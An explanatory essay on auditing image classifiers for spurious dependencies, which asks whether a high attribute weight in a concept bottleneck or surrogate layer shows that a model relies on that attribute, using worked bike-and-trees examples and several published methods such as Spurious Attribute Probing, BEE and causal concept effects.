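# Spurious and causal attributes in vision models: what a high attribute weight does and does not show

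## Attributes, weights and what an audit tries to find out

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "mountain bike" or "fireboat". It learns from labelled examples, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it relies on the object the label names. If most of the fireboats in the training pictures float on open water, water is a good clue, and the classifier may come to rely on it. This is called a spurious dependency, because the output changes with something that isn't part of what the class means. An audit is an attempt to find such dependencies before they cause trouble.

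In one kind of audit, the auditor describes each picture by a list of attributes, which are nameable properties or objects such as "wheels", "trees" or "road". The auditor then fits a number, called a weight, for each pairing of attribute and class, and looks at the largest weights. Suppose an audit of a mountain bike classifier gives "trees" one of the largest weights. Trees are not part of a bike, so the auditor needs to find out whether this weight reveals a flaw in the classifier.

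The example adapts one from *Black Sheep in the Herd*, in which Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) asked a language model what a mountain bike looks like. The model listed trees and road alongside wheels, handle and basket. The high weights they report are for other classes ("sea" and "lake" for fireboat, "grass" and "path" for park bench), so the weight on "trees" is hypothetical. But their detection method, Spurious Attribute Probing, does rely on inferring a flaw from a high weight.

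### From a picture to a class score

The auditor needs a number for how strongly each attribute seems present in each picture. Earlier systems needed a person to annotate every picture by hand, but vision-language models can compute this number automatically. A model such as CLIP has one encoder for images and another for texts, and both turn their input into a vector, a long list of numbers, in the same space. The attribute score is the dot product of the picture's vector with the vector for a text such as "trees", and it is large when the two point the same way. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) then rescales each attribute's scores so that the lowest in the training set becomes 0 and the highest 1. The score measures how closely the picture resembles the text, so it can be active even when the attribute isn't visible. In the same work, the score for "tail" is active on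 pictures that show only a cat's face.

A linear layer turns attribute scores into class scores. For a class *c* it computes

*z*<sub>c</sub> = *b*<sub>c</sub> + *w*<sub>c1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>c2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>cK</sub>*s*<sub>K</sub>,

where *s*<sub>j</sub> is the score of attribute *j*, *w*<sub>cj</sub> is the weight of that attribute for the class, and *b*<sub>c</sub> is a constant, the bias. The class with the highest total wins. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the right classes tend to win on the labelled pictures. *AdaCBM* (2024) treats each product of weight and score as one attribute's contribution to the class. A classifier of this design is a concept bottleneck model, because everything it uses from the picture has to pass through the attribute scores. In an early version, *Language in a Bottle* (2022), the language model GPT-3 proposed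 the attributes, and the learned weights stood for the importance of each one.

Here is the sum for a mountain bike photographed in a forest and for the same bike on a beach, with invented numbers, three attributes and no bias term.

| Attribute | Weight for "mountain bike" | Score in forest | Product | Score on beach | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheels | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| trees | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
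| handlebars | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Class score | | | 7.1 | | 4.7 |

A rival class, "tricycle", has weights of 5 for wheels, 0 for trees and 1 for handlebars. It scores 4.6 in both places, so "mountain bike" wins easily in the forest and barely on the beach. The weight of "trees" is part of the layer's rule for "mountain bike", so it is 3 in both pictures. Its contribution is the result of applying that rule to one picture, and it falls from 2.7 in the forest to 0.3 on the beach.

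In this example the linear layer is itself the classifier. Often, though, the model under audit is another network, and the auditor fits the linear layer as a surrogate, a simpler model used to explain the complicated one. This difference matters a good deal for what a weight can show.

### Five claims

An auditor who announces that the bike classifier "relies on trees" may have any of five things in mind:

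1. Trees and mountain bikes appear together in the data.
2. A fitted layer gives "trees" a high weight for "mountain bike".
3. The audited model's output depends on trees: change the trees, hold the rest of the picture fixed, and the output changes.
4. Trees do not belong to what "mountain bike" means.
5. The dependency causes errors when bikes and trees come apart.

It is easy to slide from the top of this list to the bottom. But each claim can hold without the one after it.

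An attribute can co-occur with a class and still get a small weight. Trees may stand behind most of the bikes in a collection and also behind most of its tents, deer and log cabins. Trees then do little to distinguish bikes from the other classes, so there is no reason for training to give them a large weight. Or the attribute list may include "trail", which carries the same information and gets the weight instead. Co-occurrence is also normal in photographs. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of MSCOCO, a widely used collection in which objects frequently appear in characteristic settings. An audit that treated co-occurrence alone as proof of a fault would therefore fault nearly all classifiers.

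A high weight does not guarantee that the audited model depends on the attribute. Suppose the auditor trained the layer as a surrogate on the correct labels. "Trees" may get a high weight because it helps the surrogate predict those labels, even though the audited network uses only the frame and tyres. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) argues that a newly trained linear classifier replaces CLIP's original decision rule, so explanations drawn from the new rule may not be faithful to the original.

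Dependency is a fact about a particular model, and the data alone do not fix it. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compares two models, InternVL and LLaVA, on full scenes and on single objects with the background masked out. Without the background, InternVL's accuracy at naming the object fell from 91% to 76%. LLaVA's rose from 62% to 71%. The same alteration hurt one model and helped the other, which no count of how often objects and backgrounds occur together could have predicted. (Masking a whole background does not, of course, single out any one attribute in it.)

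A model's dependence on a prominent attribute is not always a problem. Removing the wheels should change the output, because wheels are a core attribute, meaning they are part of the object. Trees are a non-core attribute, which appears with the object but isn't part of it. Measuring the model can't determine whether an attribute is core, because that depends on what the class means. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi had crowd workers make this judgment. The workers saw images with heatmaps over the region that activated an internal feature of a network, and decided by majority vote whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or background. They labeled 160 of 1,160 feature-class pairs as spurious, but a label that places a feature outside the main object doesn't show how much the output depends on that feature.

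Whether an attribute is spurious also depends on the class. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), describe a feature, probably "mountain", that is spurious for alpine ibex but essential for valley. Trees would be essential for "forest".

Dependency on a non-core attribute does not always cause errors. In the worked example, the layer uses "trees" but still classifies the bike on the beach correctly, by 4.7 to 4.6. If the bike is turned a little, so that the score for handlebars drops from 0.6 to 0.4, "mountain bike" gets 4.3 on the beach and "tricycle" gets 4.4, and the classifier is wrong. In the forest, the turned bike would still be classified correctly, by 6.7 to 4.4. The dependency can also make the classifier find a mountain bike where there is none. A forest with no bike in it, scoring 0.9 for trees and 0.1 for each of the other two attributes,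 gets 3.3 for "mountain bike" and 0.6 for "tricycle".

Waterbirds is a benchmark made by pasting birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Of its 4,795 training pictures, only 240 show a water bird on land or a land bird on water. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a standard network with those 240 pictures included and again with them removed. Its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst was 74.9% with them and 33.4% without. Random guessing between the two classes would score about 50%, so a network would be unlikely to do this badly unless the background was driving its answers.

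Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, built a similar test with four dog breeds. Each breed is paired with particular backgrounds in training, and the pairings are swapped when the model is tested. In the hardest version, a standard network got 47% right. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related to the object.

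*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case for mountain bikes. The researchers searched all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and flagged "forest" as a spurious feature for the class "mountain bike", for which *Salient ImageNet* had reported none. They then collected photographs that show a flagged feature without the object, 75 for each of 100 classes, including mountain bike. They kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers named the absent object. The photographs therefore show that such failures occur, but they cannot give a failure rate, because they were chosen partly for making classifiers fail. They also do not isolate the effect of trees, since a photograph of a forest tends to contain paths, shade and a lot of green as well.

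*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), a later paper from the same group, found more than 19,000 clusters of similar pictures on which vision-language models report an object that is not there. Such a cluster is good evidence of a systematic error, but it does not by itself show which cue is responsible.

### Why an attribute and a class appear together

Pictures of mountain bikes show wheels because mountain bikes have wheels. New pictures will show them too, unless the wheels are cropped out or the bike has been taken apart.

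Trees often appear in pictures of mountain bikes because people ride mountain bikes in woods. New pictures will mostly show the same pattern, but a mountain bike is still a mountain bike without trees around it. The pattern comes from a confounder, a third factor that makes two others vary together. Here the confounder is the decision to ride off-road, which puts both the bike and the trees in the picture, though neither causes the other to be there.

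A non-causal relationship can be both stable and useful. Bell and Wang (2026) give an example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not change the brightness, but a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well.

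However, a pattern may be stable only within a certain range of data. Bell and Wang also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise a metal token which technicians place on the patient before taking a chest X-ray. Hospitals position the token slightly differently, so it gave a clue to which hospital the X-ray came from and how common pneumonia was there. The pattern would have held in more X-rays from the same hospitals, but it could fail in X-rays from a new one.

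The remaining source is luck. A small set of bike pictures can happen to contain many clouds even if bike pictures in general are no cloudier than others. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list such sampling noise among the origins of spurious correlations, along with biased selection of the data and the over-representation of some groups. It is a real possibility when data are scarce. Tian and colleagues train on 16 pictures per class. If clouds appear in half of all photographs, whatever their class, the probability that at least 12 of 16 bike pictures contain clouds is 2,517/65,536, or about 3.8%. An auditor who checks 100 attributes as common as clouds should therefore expect about four of them to look associated with bikes by luck alone. With 1,600 bike pictures, a share of 75% or more would almost never arise by chance.

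Statisticians commonly call a correlation "spurious" whether it comes from chance or from confounding, because neither kind is causal. Auditors need to treat the two separately, because adding more images from the same source will make a chance correlation disappear but will only make a confounded one look more reliable.

### Two kinds of false positive

An audit can therefore be wrong about "trees" in two ways. Bikes and trees may have appeared together by chance, only in this sample, or the audited model may never have used trees, even if they regularly appear with bikes. By false positives, Tian and colleagues mean chance associations, and they take a low weight as a sign that an attribute's presence may be coincidental. Sorting attributes this way isn't safe, because models do not ignore coincidences.

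Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a visual pattern to a few training pictures of one class, trained a network, and then added the same pattern to test pictures. They counted how often the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than a threshold (0.1 where there are ten classes). With one of their patterns, random noise over the whole picture, the count rose significantly on all three datasets when only one to three training pictures out of 50,000 or more carried it.

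These patterns were planted deliberately, but a training algorithm has no access to the reason a pattern is there. Ordinary scenery can have the same effect. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues removed every training picture with a given setting, such as autumn, and put back a few that all showed one class of object. Ten pictures, less than 0.02% of the training data, were enough to affect the network's predictions significantly in five of nine trials. They also mention a face classifier whose training set contained an image of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then assigned a higher likelihood of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

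A model can depend on an attribute even if its co-occurrence in the data is accidental. An auditor who removes "trees" from the list because the co-occurrence was a fluke may discard a true finding, while one who keeps it because the co-occurrence is solid may report a dependency the model doesn't have. Ordinary testing does little to distinguish these cases. In the planted-pattern experiments, accuracy on unaltered test pictures was nearly the same whether or not the network had learned the pattern.

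## The view that a high weight reveals a spurious dependency

Test accuracy does little to show whether a mountain bike classifier relies on trees, so the obvious place for an auditor to start is the weights. Some auditors treat a large weight on "trees" as enough evidence that the classifier uses trees, and so has a spurious dependency.

### Why a weight looks like good evidence

When the linear layer is the classifier, a high weight on an attribute means, almost by definition, that the classifier uses that attribute. If the score for attribute *j* rises by *δ* and the other attribute scores stay the same, the score for class *c* rises by exactly *w*<sub>cj</sub>*δ* for any image. This is why the bike in the earlier example scores 2.4 more in the forest than on the beach.

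The effect of a weight on the prediction also depends on the weights for other classes. The gap between the scores of two classes, *c* and *d*, changes by (*w*<sub>cj</sub> − *w*<sub>dj</sub>)*δ*. Adding 5 to the weight of "trees" for every class would therefore change no prediction. The weight of 3 for "mountain bike" makes a difference because the weight for "tricycle" is 0.

The view is also attractive because the attributes have names. Anyone can compare "trees: 3" with what they know about bikes, but they can't interpret "feature 1,207: 3" until someone works out what that feature responds to.

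An auditor can also inspect a classifier's weights when there are no errors to study. Finding dependencies from the classifier's mistakes requires test pictures of bikes without trees or trees without bikes, and a test set from the same source as the training set may contain hardly any. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) make this the main argument for their method, which identifies dependencies from the weights and needs no such pictures.

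### From unnamed features to named attributes

The idea is older than the use of named attributes. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treated a trained network as two parts: a deep stack of layers that turns a picture into 2,048 numerical features, and a final linear layer that turns those features into class scores. Nobody can read 2,048 weights per class, so they fitted a new final layer that uses far fewer. The fitting minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights *β*,

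*λ* [ (1 − *α*) ½‖*β*‖₂² + *α*‖*β*‖₁ ],

in which the last term, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, pushes most of them to exactly zero. The number *λ* sets how strong the penalty is, and *α* sets the balance between its two terms. For ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough, and accuracy fell only from 74.03% to 72.24%. Wong and colleagues argue that the features left in such a layer "entirely determine the model's behavior".

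Their measurements show why the number of weights matters. They let each layer use only its ten highest-weighted features per class, and then only the remaining ones. The sparse layer got 69.78% right with the top ten and 10.84% with the rest. The original, dense layer got 58.46% with the top ten and 55.22% with the rest, so its ten largest weights did little better than the two thousand smaller ones. The result was more extreme for the dense layer of a model that classified the sentiment of sentences. Its top five features gave 53.10%, close to guessing, while the remaining features gave 91.28%, almost as good as the full layer's 91.51%. Those top weights were all part of the computation, but an auditor who read only them would have learned almost nothing about how the model decides.

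Wong and colleagues used human judgment rather than the weights to decide which features were spurious. For each feature, they showed crowd workers pictures from two classes that strongly activated it and asked whether the shared pattern belonged to the objects or to their surroundings. They then edited pictures to check the answers. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse model predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". These edits consistently changed the sparse layer's prediction, but they changed the original dense layer's prediction only in some cases.

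Wong and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a text model that flags toxic comments. The model had been retrained to stop it from treating words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer suggested that it now used such words as evidence *against* toxicity. The researchers tested this by adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments, which changed the verdict to non-toxic 74.4% of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the standard model. The finding largely carried over to the standard model, which is the one people would use, but the edits were needed to show this.

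Teotia, Mao and Vondrick (2022), in *Finding Spuriously Correlated Visual Attributes*, map a network's internal features onto named visual attributes with one linear step, then train a linear classifier to predict the classes from those attributes. A person still has to decide whether "trees" is a spurious attribute of "mountain bike", but can do so by reading a word instead of studying a set of pictures. The paper's stated aim is to find spurious attributes in a dataset, which is more modest than showing what a particular model depends on.

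### Spurious Attribute Probing, step by step

Tian and colleagues set out to remove the person from the process. They adapt CLIP to a new task using a handful of pictures per class. Some adaptation methods add attributes to the text for each class, so that CLIP compares a picture with "mountain bike" plus a list such as wheels, handle and trees. The attributes for all classes make up the attribute pool, and Spurious Attribute Probing is a procedure for finding the ones that would mislead the model.

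Tian and colleagues begin by showing training pictures of a class to GPT-4V, a language model that accepts pictures as well as text. They ask it to list all the visual cues in the photo, to say whether the listed objects are part of the class, and to describe in detail the class as it appears in the photo. The first two answers together give the non-core attributes, and the third gives the core ones.

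The next step is to fit the weights of a concept bottleneck model. If the rows of a matrix *E* are CLIP's vectors for the attributes, and *φ*(*x*) is its vector for picture *x*, then

*g* = *φ*(*x*) · *E*<sup>T</sup> and prediction = softmax(*g* · *W*<sup>T</sup>),

where *g* is the list of attribute scores, *W* is the matrix of attribute weights, and softmax is a function that turns class scores into probabilities. Every class gets a weight for every attribute in the pool, including the attributes that GPT-4V listed for other classes.

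Non-core attributes with a weight of at least a threshold *γ* then count as spurious for the class, and the rest are kept. The range of weights varies too much across classes for a single threshold to suit them all. Tian and colleagues therefore set *γ* for each class to the lowest weight among its core attributes, so the rule flags any non-core attribute that weighs at least as much as some part of the object.

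In the mountain bike example, the core attributes "wheels" and "handlebars" have weights of 4 and 2, so the threshold is 2 and "trees", at 3, counts as spurious. Suppose the pool also contains "road", with a weight of 1, and GPT-4V adds "basket" to the core list. Few mountain bikes have baskets, so its weight might be 0.3. The threshold would then drop to 0.3, and the rule would also flag "road", even though its weight is still 1. Whether a non-core attribute counts as spurious can therefore depend on how completely GPT-4V lists the parts of a bike.

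Tian and colleagues take a high weight on a non-core attribute as a sign that the attribute correlates strongly with the class and that it strongly influences the vision-language model's decisions. They take a low weight as a sign of coincidence. The procedure relies on a high weight to show both correlation and influence, although the weight comes from a surrogate that they train on CLIP's scores and the correct labels.

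### What the accuracy gains support

The first piece of evidence is a manual study. For each class, Tian and colleagues looked at five training pictures with heatmaps, consulted Wikipedia and ChatGPT, and decided whether each attribute belonged to the main object. The attributes that did not made up 5.72% of the pool of one adaptation method, CPL, and 6.06% of the pool of another, ArGue. After they deleted these attributes, accuracy on classes the model had not seen during adaptation rose from 65.30% to 67.66% for CPL and from 66.07% to 67.69% for ArGue, averaged over four datasets. Accuracy on the classes used in adaptation also rose slightly.

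The gains were much larger on the counter group, which contains only test pictures without the suspected attributes. CPL's accuracy rose from 45.86% to 53.54% and ArGue's from 44.70% to 52.38%. The deletion removed about 14% of CPL's errors on the counter group and about 7% of its errors on the full test, so the greater room for improvement on the counter group doesn't account for the difference. One would expect this pattern if the scenery in the class descriptions had been misleading the model, since scenery doesn't help with pictures that lack it.

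Tian and colleagues chose these attributes by asking whether each was part of the object, without using the weights. The experiment is good evidence that non-core attributes harm these two methods, but it cannot show that a high weight identifies the harmful ones.

It also lacks an obvious control, since none of their experiments deletes an equal number of attributes at random. Some of the gain might therefore come from having a shorter list. The omission may well do little to weaken their case. They cite 2023 work by Roth and others in which replacing attributes with random strings sometimes caused no notable loss of accuracy. If the content of most attributes matters so little, deleting a random 6% should change almost nothing, and the comparison would have strengthened their case.

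With Spurious Attribute Probing in place of the hand selection, the figures for new categories on the same four datasets average 67.69% for CPL and 67.14% for ArGue. The automatic procedure equalled the hand selection for CPL and achieved about two thirds of its gain for ArGue. That is a good result for a method meant to save labour, but it doesn't show what the weights contributed, because GPT-4V had separated the core attributes from the rest before the weights were used.

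For four classes, Tian and colleagues also list the flagged attributes and compare their average weight with the average over all attributes. The flagged attributes for mountain bike are trees, road, mountain and swamp. The paper gives no separate figure for trees, but the four together average 74.81%, against 43.02% for the whole list. Tian and colleagues take this gap as further proof that the model is biased. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure selected these attributes for their high weights. Random weights would also produce a gap. If they were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and an auditor flagged every attribute above 50%, the flagged attributes would average 75% and the whole list 50%.

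The remaining evidence comes from a training remedy, Spurious Attribute Shielding. If "streetlight" is a flagged attribute for "vehicle", Tian and colleagues generate 16 pictures of streetlights, treat them as an extra class, and train the model to tell vehicles from streetlights alongside its main task. Extra training pictures might help whatever they show, so they tested this with three adaptation methods on 11 datasets. Average accuracy was 72.94% with 16 real pictures per class, 73.53% with 16 generated pictures of the class itself added, 74.34% with 16 more real ones added, and 76.36% with pictures of the flagged attributes added.

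This control does its job, and the quantity of data cannot explain the gain. It leaves open whether the extra pictures had to show highly weighted attributes, since pictures of any scenery might teach a model to separate objects from their surroundings. A further experiment bears on that. Tian and colleagues varied the threshold and recorded the accuracy on new categories, averaged over 11 datasets and 11 adaptation methods:

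| Threshold | Accuracy on new categories |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 74.82% |
| 0.8 | 75.30% |
| 0.6 | 76.01% |
| 0.4 | 76.41% |
| 0.2 | 76.60% |
| 0.0 | 76.21% |
| Adaptive rule | 77.36% |

At a threshold of 1.0, accuracy was the same to two decimal places as without the remedy, so the procedure evidently flagged no attributes. At 0.0, it apparently flagged every non-core attribute. Flagging all of them instead of none raised accuracy by 1.39 points, and the adaptive rule added another 1.15. More than half of the total gain of 2.54 points was therefore possible without selecting attributes by weight.

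The other 1.15 points suggest that the weights carry some information. It is hard to say how much, because the settings also differ in how many extra classes they create, and the best fixed threshold beats no selection by only 0.39 points. Tian and colleagues do not report a fair test, which would give each class as many non-core attributes as the adaptive rule flags but pick them at random.

Another of their results is clearer evidence for the weights. They ranked the ImageNet classes by how far the average weight of the flagged attributes exceeded the average weight of all attributes, and applied the remedy only to the top tenth. With two adaptation methods, this kept more than 80% of the gain from treating every class (0.92 of 1.11 points and 1.19 of 1.45). If the weights were noise, we might expect a much smaller gain from treating a tenth of the classes. But the classes share most of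 the parameters that this training adjusts, so treating any tenth of them might help the others too. A comparison with a random tenth would show whether the ranking matters, but they don't report that either.

All these experiments measure accuracy, and none of them checks whether the model depends on each attribute the procedure flagged. A test with handwritten digits comes closest to having a known answer, because each digit had its own background colour during training. GPT-4V named attributes such as "green background", and the remedy raised accuracy by 12 to 13 points on test pictures with shuffled colours. But the pictures contained only a digit and its coloured background, so very few other attributes could have received a high weight.

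The gains do support a claim about non-core attributes as a group. Writing scenery into the class descriptions makes these methods generalise worse, and training against scenery makes them generalise better, especially where the usual scenery is missing. The first finding has an exception, since deleting the same kind of attribute lowered accuracy when CLIP had no training on the task. None of this justifies inferring from a high weight on "trees" that the classifier depends on trees. A test for that dependency would change the picture and keep the classifier fixed, whereas deleting "trees" from a description changes the classifier and leaves the picture the same.

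### BEE and the drift of class weights

Păduraru and colleagues changed the pictures as well. Their method, BEE (formerly WASP), uses the class weights directly instead of a separate weight for each attribute. They train a linear layer on CLIP's picture vectors, starting each class's weight vector at the text vector of the class name. Before training, a picture's score for the fire truck class depends on how closely its vector matches the text vector of "fire truck". Training then moves the weight vector towards whatever helps to classify the labelled pictures. If firefighters often stand next to fire trucks in those pictures, the weight vector may move towards the text vector of "firemen".

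To find out where the vectors have gone, Păduraru and colleagues collect candidate phrases from automatic captions of the training pictures and filter out those related to any class. For ImageNet this leaves 368,170 phrases. Each phrase *i* gets a score for each class *k*,

*s*<sub>ki</sub> = *w*<sub>k</sub> · *m*<sub>i</sub> − min<sub>k′</sub> (*w*<sub>k′</sub> · *m*<sub>i</sub>),

where *w*<sub>k</sub> is the trained weight vector of the class and *m*<sub>i</sub> is the text vector of the phrase. The first term is the score that the layer would give the phrase if it were a picture. The second is the lowest score that the phrase gets from any class, and subtracting it removes whatever the phrase adds to all classes alike. BEE ranks the phrases for each class and cuts off the list where the curve of scores bends most sharply.

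The formula is meant to follow the drift, but it contains only the final vectors. "Firemen" and "fire truck" are presumably close together in CLIP's space before any training, so a high score may partly reflect where the vector started and does not by itself show that training created the link. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open problem to separate what the layer inherited from CLIP and what it learned from the new data.

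They also tested the prediction on generated images, making 1,000 for each of several prompts and checking by hand that the pictures matched. The layer recognised a peafowl in every picture made from "a photo of a peafowl". When the prompt was "firemen and a peafowl", it recognised the bird in only 5.3% of the pictures and classified 93.4% as "fire truck", although no truck was visible. Nearly all the errors went to the one class that BEE had predicted, which would not happen if a second object simply made the bird harder to recognise.

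Their other two examples are less clear. BEE had linked "shrimp" to the class "American lobster". Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog reduced the layer's accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%, but only 37.2% of the pictures went to "American lobster". More than half went to neither class, so something besides the predicted link also affected the predictions. When a man reading a newspaper was added to pictures of a Mexican hairless dog, 36.6% went to the predicted class, "crossword". The three cases show that BEE can find real dependencies, but Păduraru and colleagues selected them for demonstration, so we can't tell from them how many of the other phrases on its lists would pass the same test.

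In medical notes about chest X-rays, a highly ranked phrase had only a slight effect. BEE linked "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note raised the share of "no finding" cases that the model detected by 2.1% and lowered the share of cases with a finding that it detected by 2.2%. The dependency is real, and even a small one may matter in a hospital, but the effect is far smaller than in the firemen and peafowl example.

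Păduraru and colleagues also tested many other ImageNet classifiers on the peafowl pictures. AlexNet, an early network, got 4.6% of the pictures with firemen right. ResNet-50, a widely used design, got 30.1% with one published set of weights and 80.1% with another. The largest vision transformer tested got more than 99%. All the classifiers recognised the peafowl in the pictures without firemen. The weights of one layer had revealed a pattern that many models trained on ImageNet pick up, but each model had to be tested to find out whether and how strongly it depends on that pattern.

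Their last experiment includes a random control, which Tian and colleagues lack. They removed from the training data every example that ran against the spurious pattern, such as pictures of water birds on land. They then trained the layer with an added penalty that pushes the weight vectors of all classes to be equally similar to each phrase on a given list, so that these phrases don't favor any class. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 43.2% without the penalty, 46.6% with a list of random phrases that had passed the same filter, and 57.9% with BEE's list. On a collection of online comments, the three figures were 18.6%, 19.1% and 31.3%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they barely differed, at 9.6%, 9.4% and 10.4%. On two of the three datasets, then, penalizing phrases chosen by their trained weights improved accuracy much more than penalizing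 random phrases from the same candidates.

### Comparing weights with co-occurrence

A weight might be more informative when combined with a count of how often the attribute and the class appear together. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, include such a comparison in their map of the inside of a vision transformer. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the transformer's internal layers compute while using only a few active features at a time. They call these features concepts and interpret each one by looking at the pictures that activate it most. The weight of the link between two concepts measures how strongly the output of the earlier one feeds the input of the later one.

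The analysis starts with the concept that contributes most to the score for a given class. It then measures how strongly other concepts feed into that concept, and how often they are active together with it in pictures of the class from three datasets. A concept with a high weight that rarely appears with the class is called "spurious". One that appears often but has a low weight is called "non-discriminative", since it probably occurs with many other classes too. If both numbers are high, the concept is called "causal".

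A model can rely on an attribute that rarely appears with a class if the attribute is even rarer elsewhere. Their example for "freight car" is graffiti. Suppose that one freight car in ten has graffiti on it and that almost nothing else in the dataset does. Graffiti is then an excellent clue that a picture shows a freight car, even though most pictures of freight cars have none.

This rule leads to nearly the opposite interpretation from Tian and colleagues', because only they consider whether the attribute is part of the object. They take a high weight on a non-core attribute to indicate that it is strongly correlated with the class, and therefore spurious. For example, "sea" has a high weight for "fireboat", and most fireboats are on the water. Tian and colleagues call the sea spurious, while the rule of Chen and colleagues would make it causal. Conversely, the rule could label a true part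 of an object as spurious if photographs seldom show it but the model gives it weight, as with the tongue of a hummingbird.

The two quantities are also not independent. Raw weights are a poor guide because they can be large between concepts that are rarely active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply each raw weight by the share of cases in which both concepts are active. A link with a raw weight of 2 between concepts that are active together in 1% of cases gets a corrected weight of 0.02, while a link with a raw weight of 0.5 and a share of 10% gets 0.05. This correction favours common pairs, so it makes "causal" verdicts easier to reach and can hide the rare but strong links that the search for spurious concepts is meant to find.

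There is good evidence that the corrected weights matter to the model. For 50 random ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues took the ten concepts with the highest corrected weights and replaced the activity of each with its average value, which removes the information it carries. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. It fell only to 48% when they chose the ten by raw weight, and to 50% when they chose them by co-occurrence. Removing random concepts did not lower accuracy. Two other models showed the same order, although in one of them, DINO, accuracy fell only from 76% to 62%. The raw weight, which most resembles the number used in an ordinary audit, was therefore a much weaker guide to a concept's influence on the output.

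The evidence for the three-way sorting is weaker. Chen and colleagues show it for two classes. They support it by noting that "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds match what Neuhaus and colleagues had already found in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. Chen and colleagues concede that their maps of the model do not fully capture causal relations.

Their experiment on Waterbirds is more convincing, but it tests another part of the method. They traced which concepts were active and influential in particular pictures, once for water backgrounds and once for land. They kept the concepts common to both, which should concern the bird, and neutralised the others. Accuracy for water birds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while neutralising the same number of random active concepts lowered it to 22%. Accuracy for land birds on land fell only from 98% to 95%. This result required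 knowing in advance that the background was the problem. They also selected the concepts by comparing pictures with different backgrounds, without using the rule about weights and co-occurrence. They report no such test for graffiti or bird feeders.

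## The view that only changing the image shows what a model depends on

An auditor can test whether a classifier depends on graffiti by adding graffiti to a picture of a freight car, leaving the rest of the picture alone, and seeing whether the class score changes. Some researchers hold that only such an intervention can establish a dependency. This is nearly true by definition, since a model depends on an attribute if changing that attribute changes its output, so the disagreement is about practice. An attribute weight is easy to compute, but it is hard to change one thing in a photograph without changing anything else. The practical questions are therefore how misleading the weights can be and how well anyone can carry out the intervention.

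### Setting an attribute and filtering for it

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) imagine a classifier trained on pictures in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, but which has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on the cars. Editing the cars out would leave its output for "bicycle" almost unchanged, yet many explanation methods would still list "car" as a reason for that output.

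The causal concept effect is meant to avoid this mistake. For trees it is

effect = E[*f*(*I*) | do(trees = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(trees = 0)],

where *f*(*I*) is the classifier's output for picture *I* and E is the average over pictures. The "do" means that someone sets the attribute instead of finding it already there. Every picture gets trees for the first average and loses them for the second, whatever it showed originally.

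An auditor who can't edit pictures might instead filter a collection, subtracting the model's average output for photographs without trees from its average for photographs with them. This is the same formula without the "do". But the photographs with trees also contain more bikes, and filtering doesn't remove that difference.

Here are invented outputs for "mountain bike" from two models:

| Picture shows | Model A | Model B |
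|---|---|---|
| bike and trees | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| bike, no trees | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| trees, no bike | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| neither | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Removing the trees from behind a bike lowers model A's output by 0.02 and model B's by 0.37. Adding trees to a picture without a bike raises A's output by 0.01 and B's by 0.37. If half of all pictures contain a bike, the causal concept effect of trees is 0.015 for A and 0.37 for B, so only B depends much on trees.

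Now suppose the auditor filters the collection by whether a picture has trees. Half of the pictures do, and bikes appear in 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Model A averages 0.83 on the pictures with trees and 0.12 on the others, a gap of about 0.72. Model B's gap is about 0.79. The two models look almost equally dependent on trees because most of each gap comes from the bikes.

Either model could also come with a high weight for "trees". A surrogate fitted to the correct labels gives "trees" the same weight for both models. Fitting the surrogate to the models' own outputs does not always help. If the collection contains only bikes among trees and treeless scenes without bikes, both models give 0.92 for the first kind of picture and 0.03 for the second, and no analysis of those outputs can tell the models apart. Someone has to produce pictures of bikes without trees and of trees without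 bikes.

The auditor does not need to know why bikes and trees appear together. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) stress the difference between a model's prediction and the attribute it predicts. The picture always causes the prediction, but it rarely makes sense to treat the picture as a cause of the attribute. For example, adding trees to the picture may change the classifier's prediction without changing whether the scene contained a bike.

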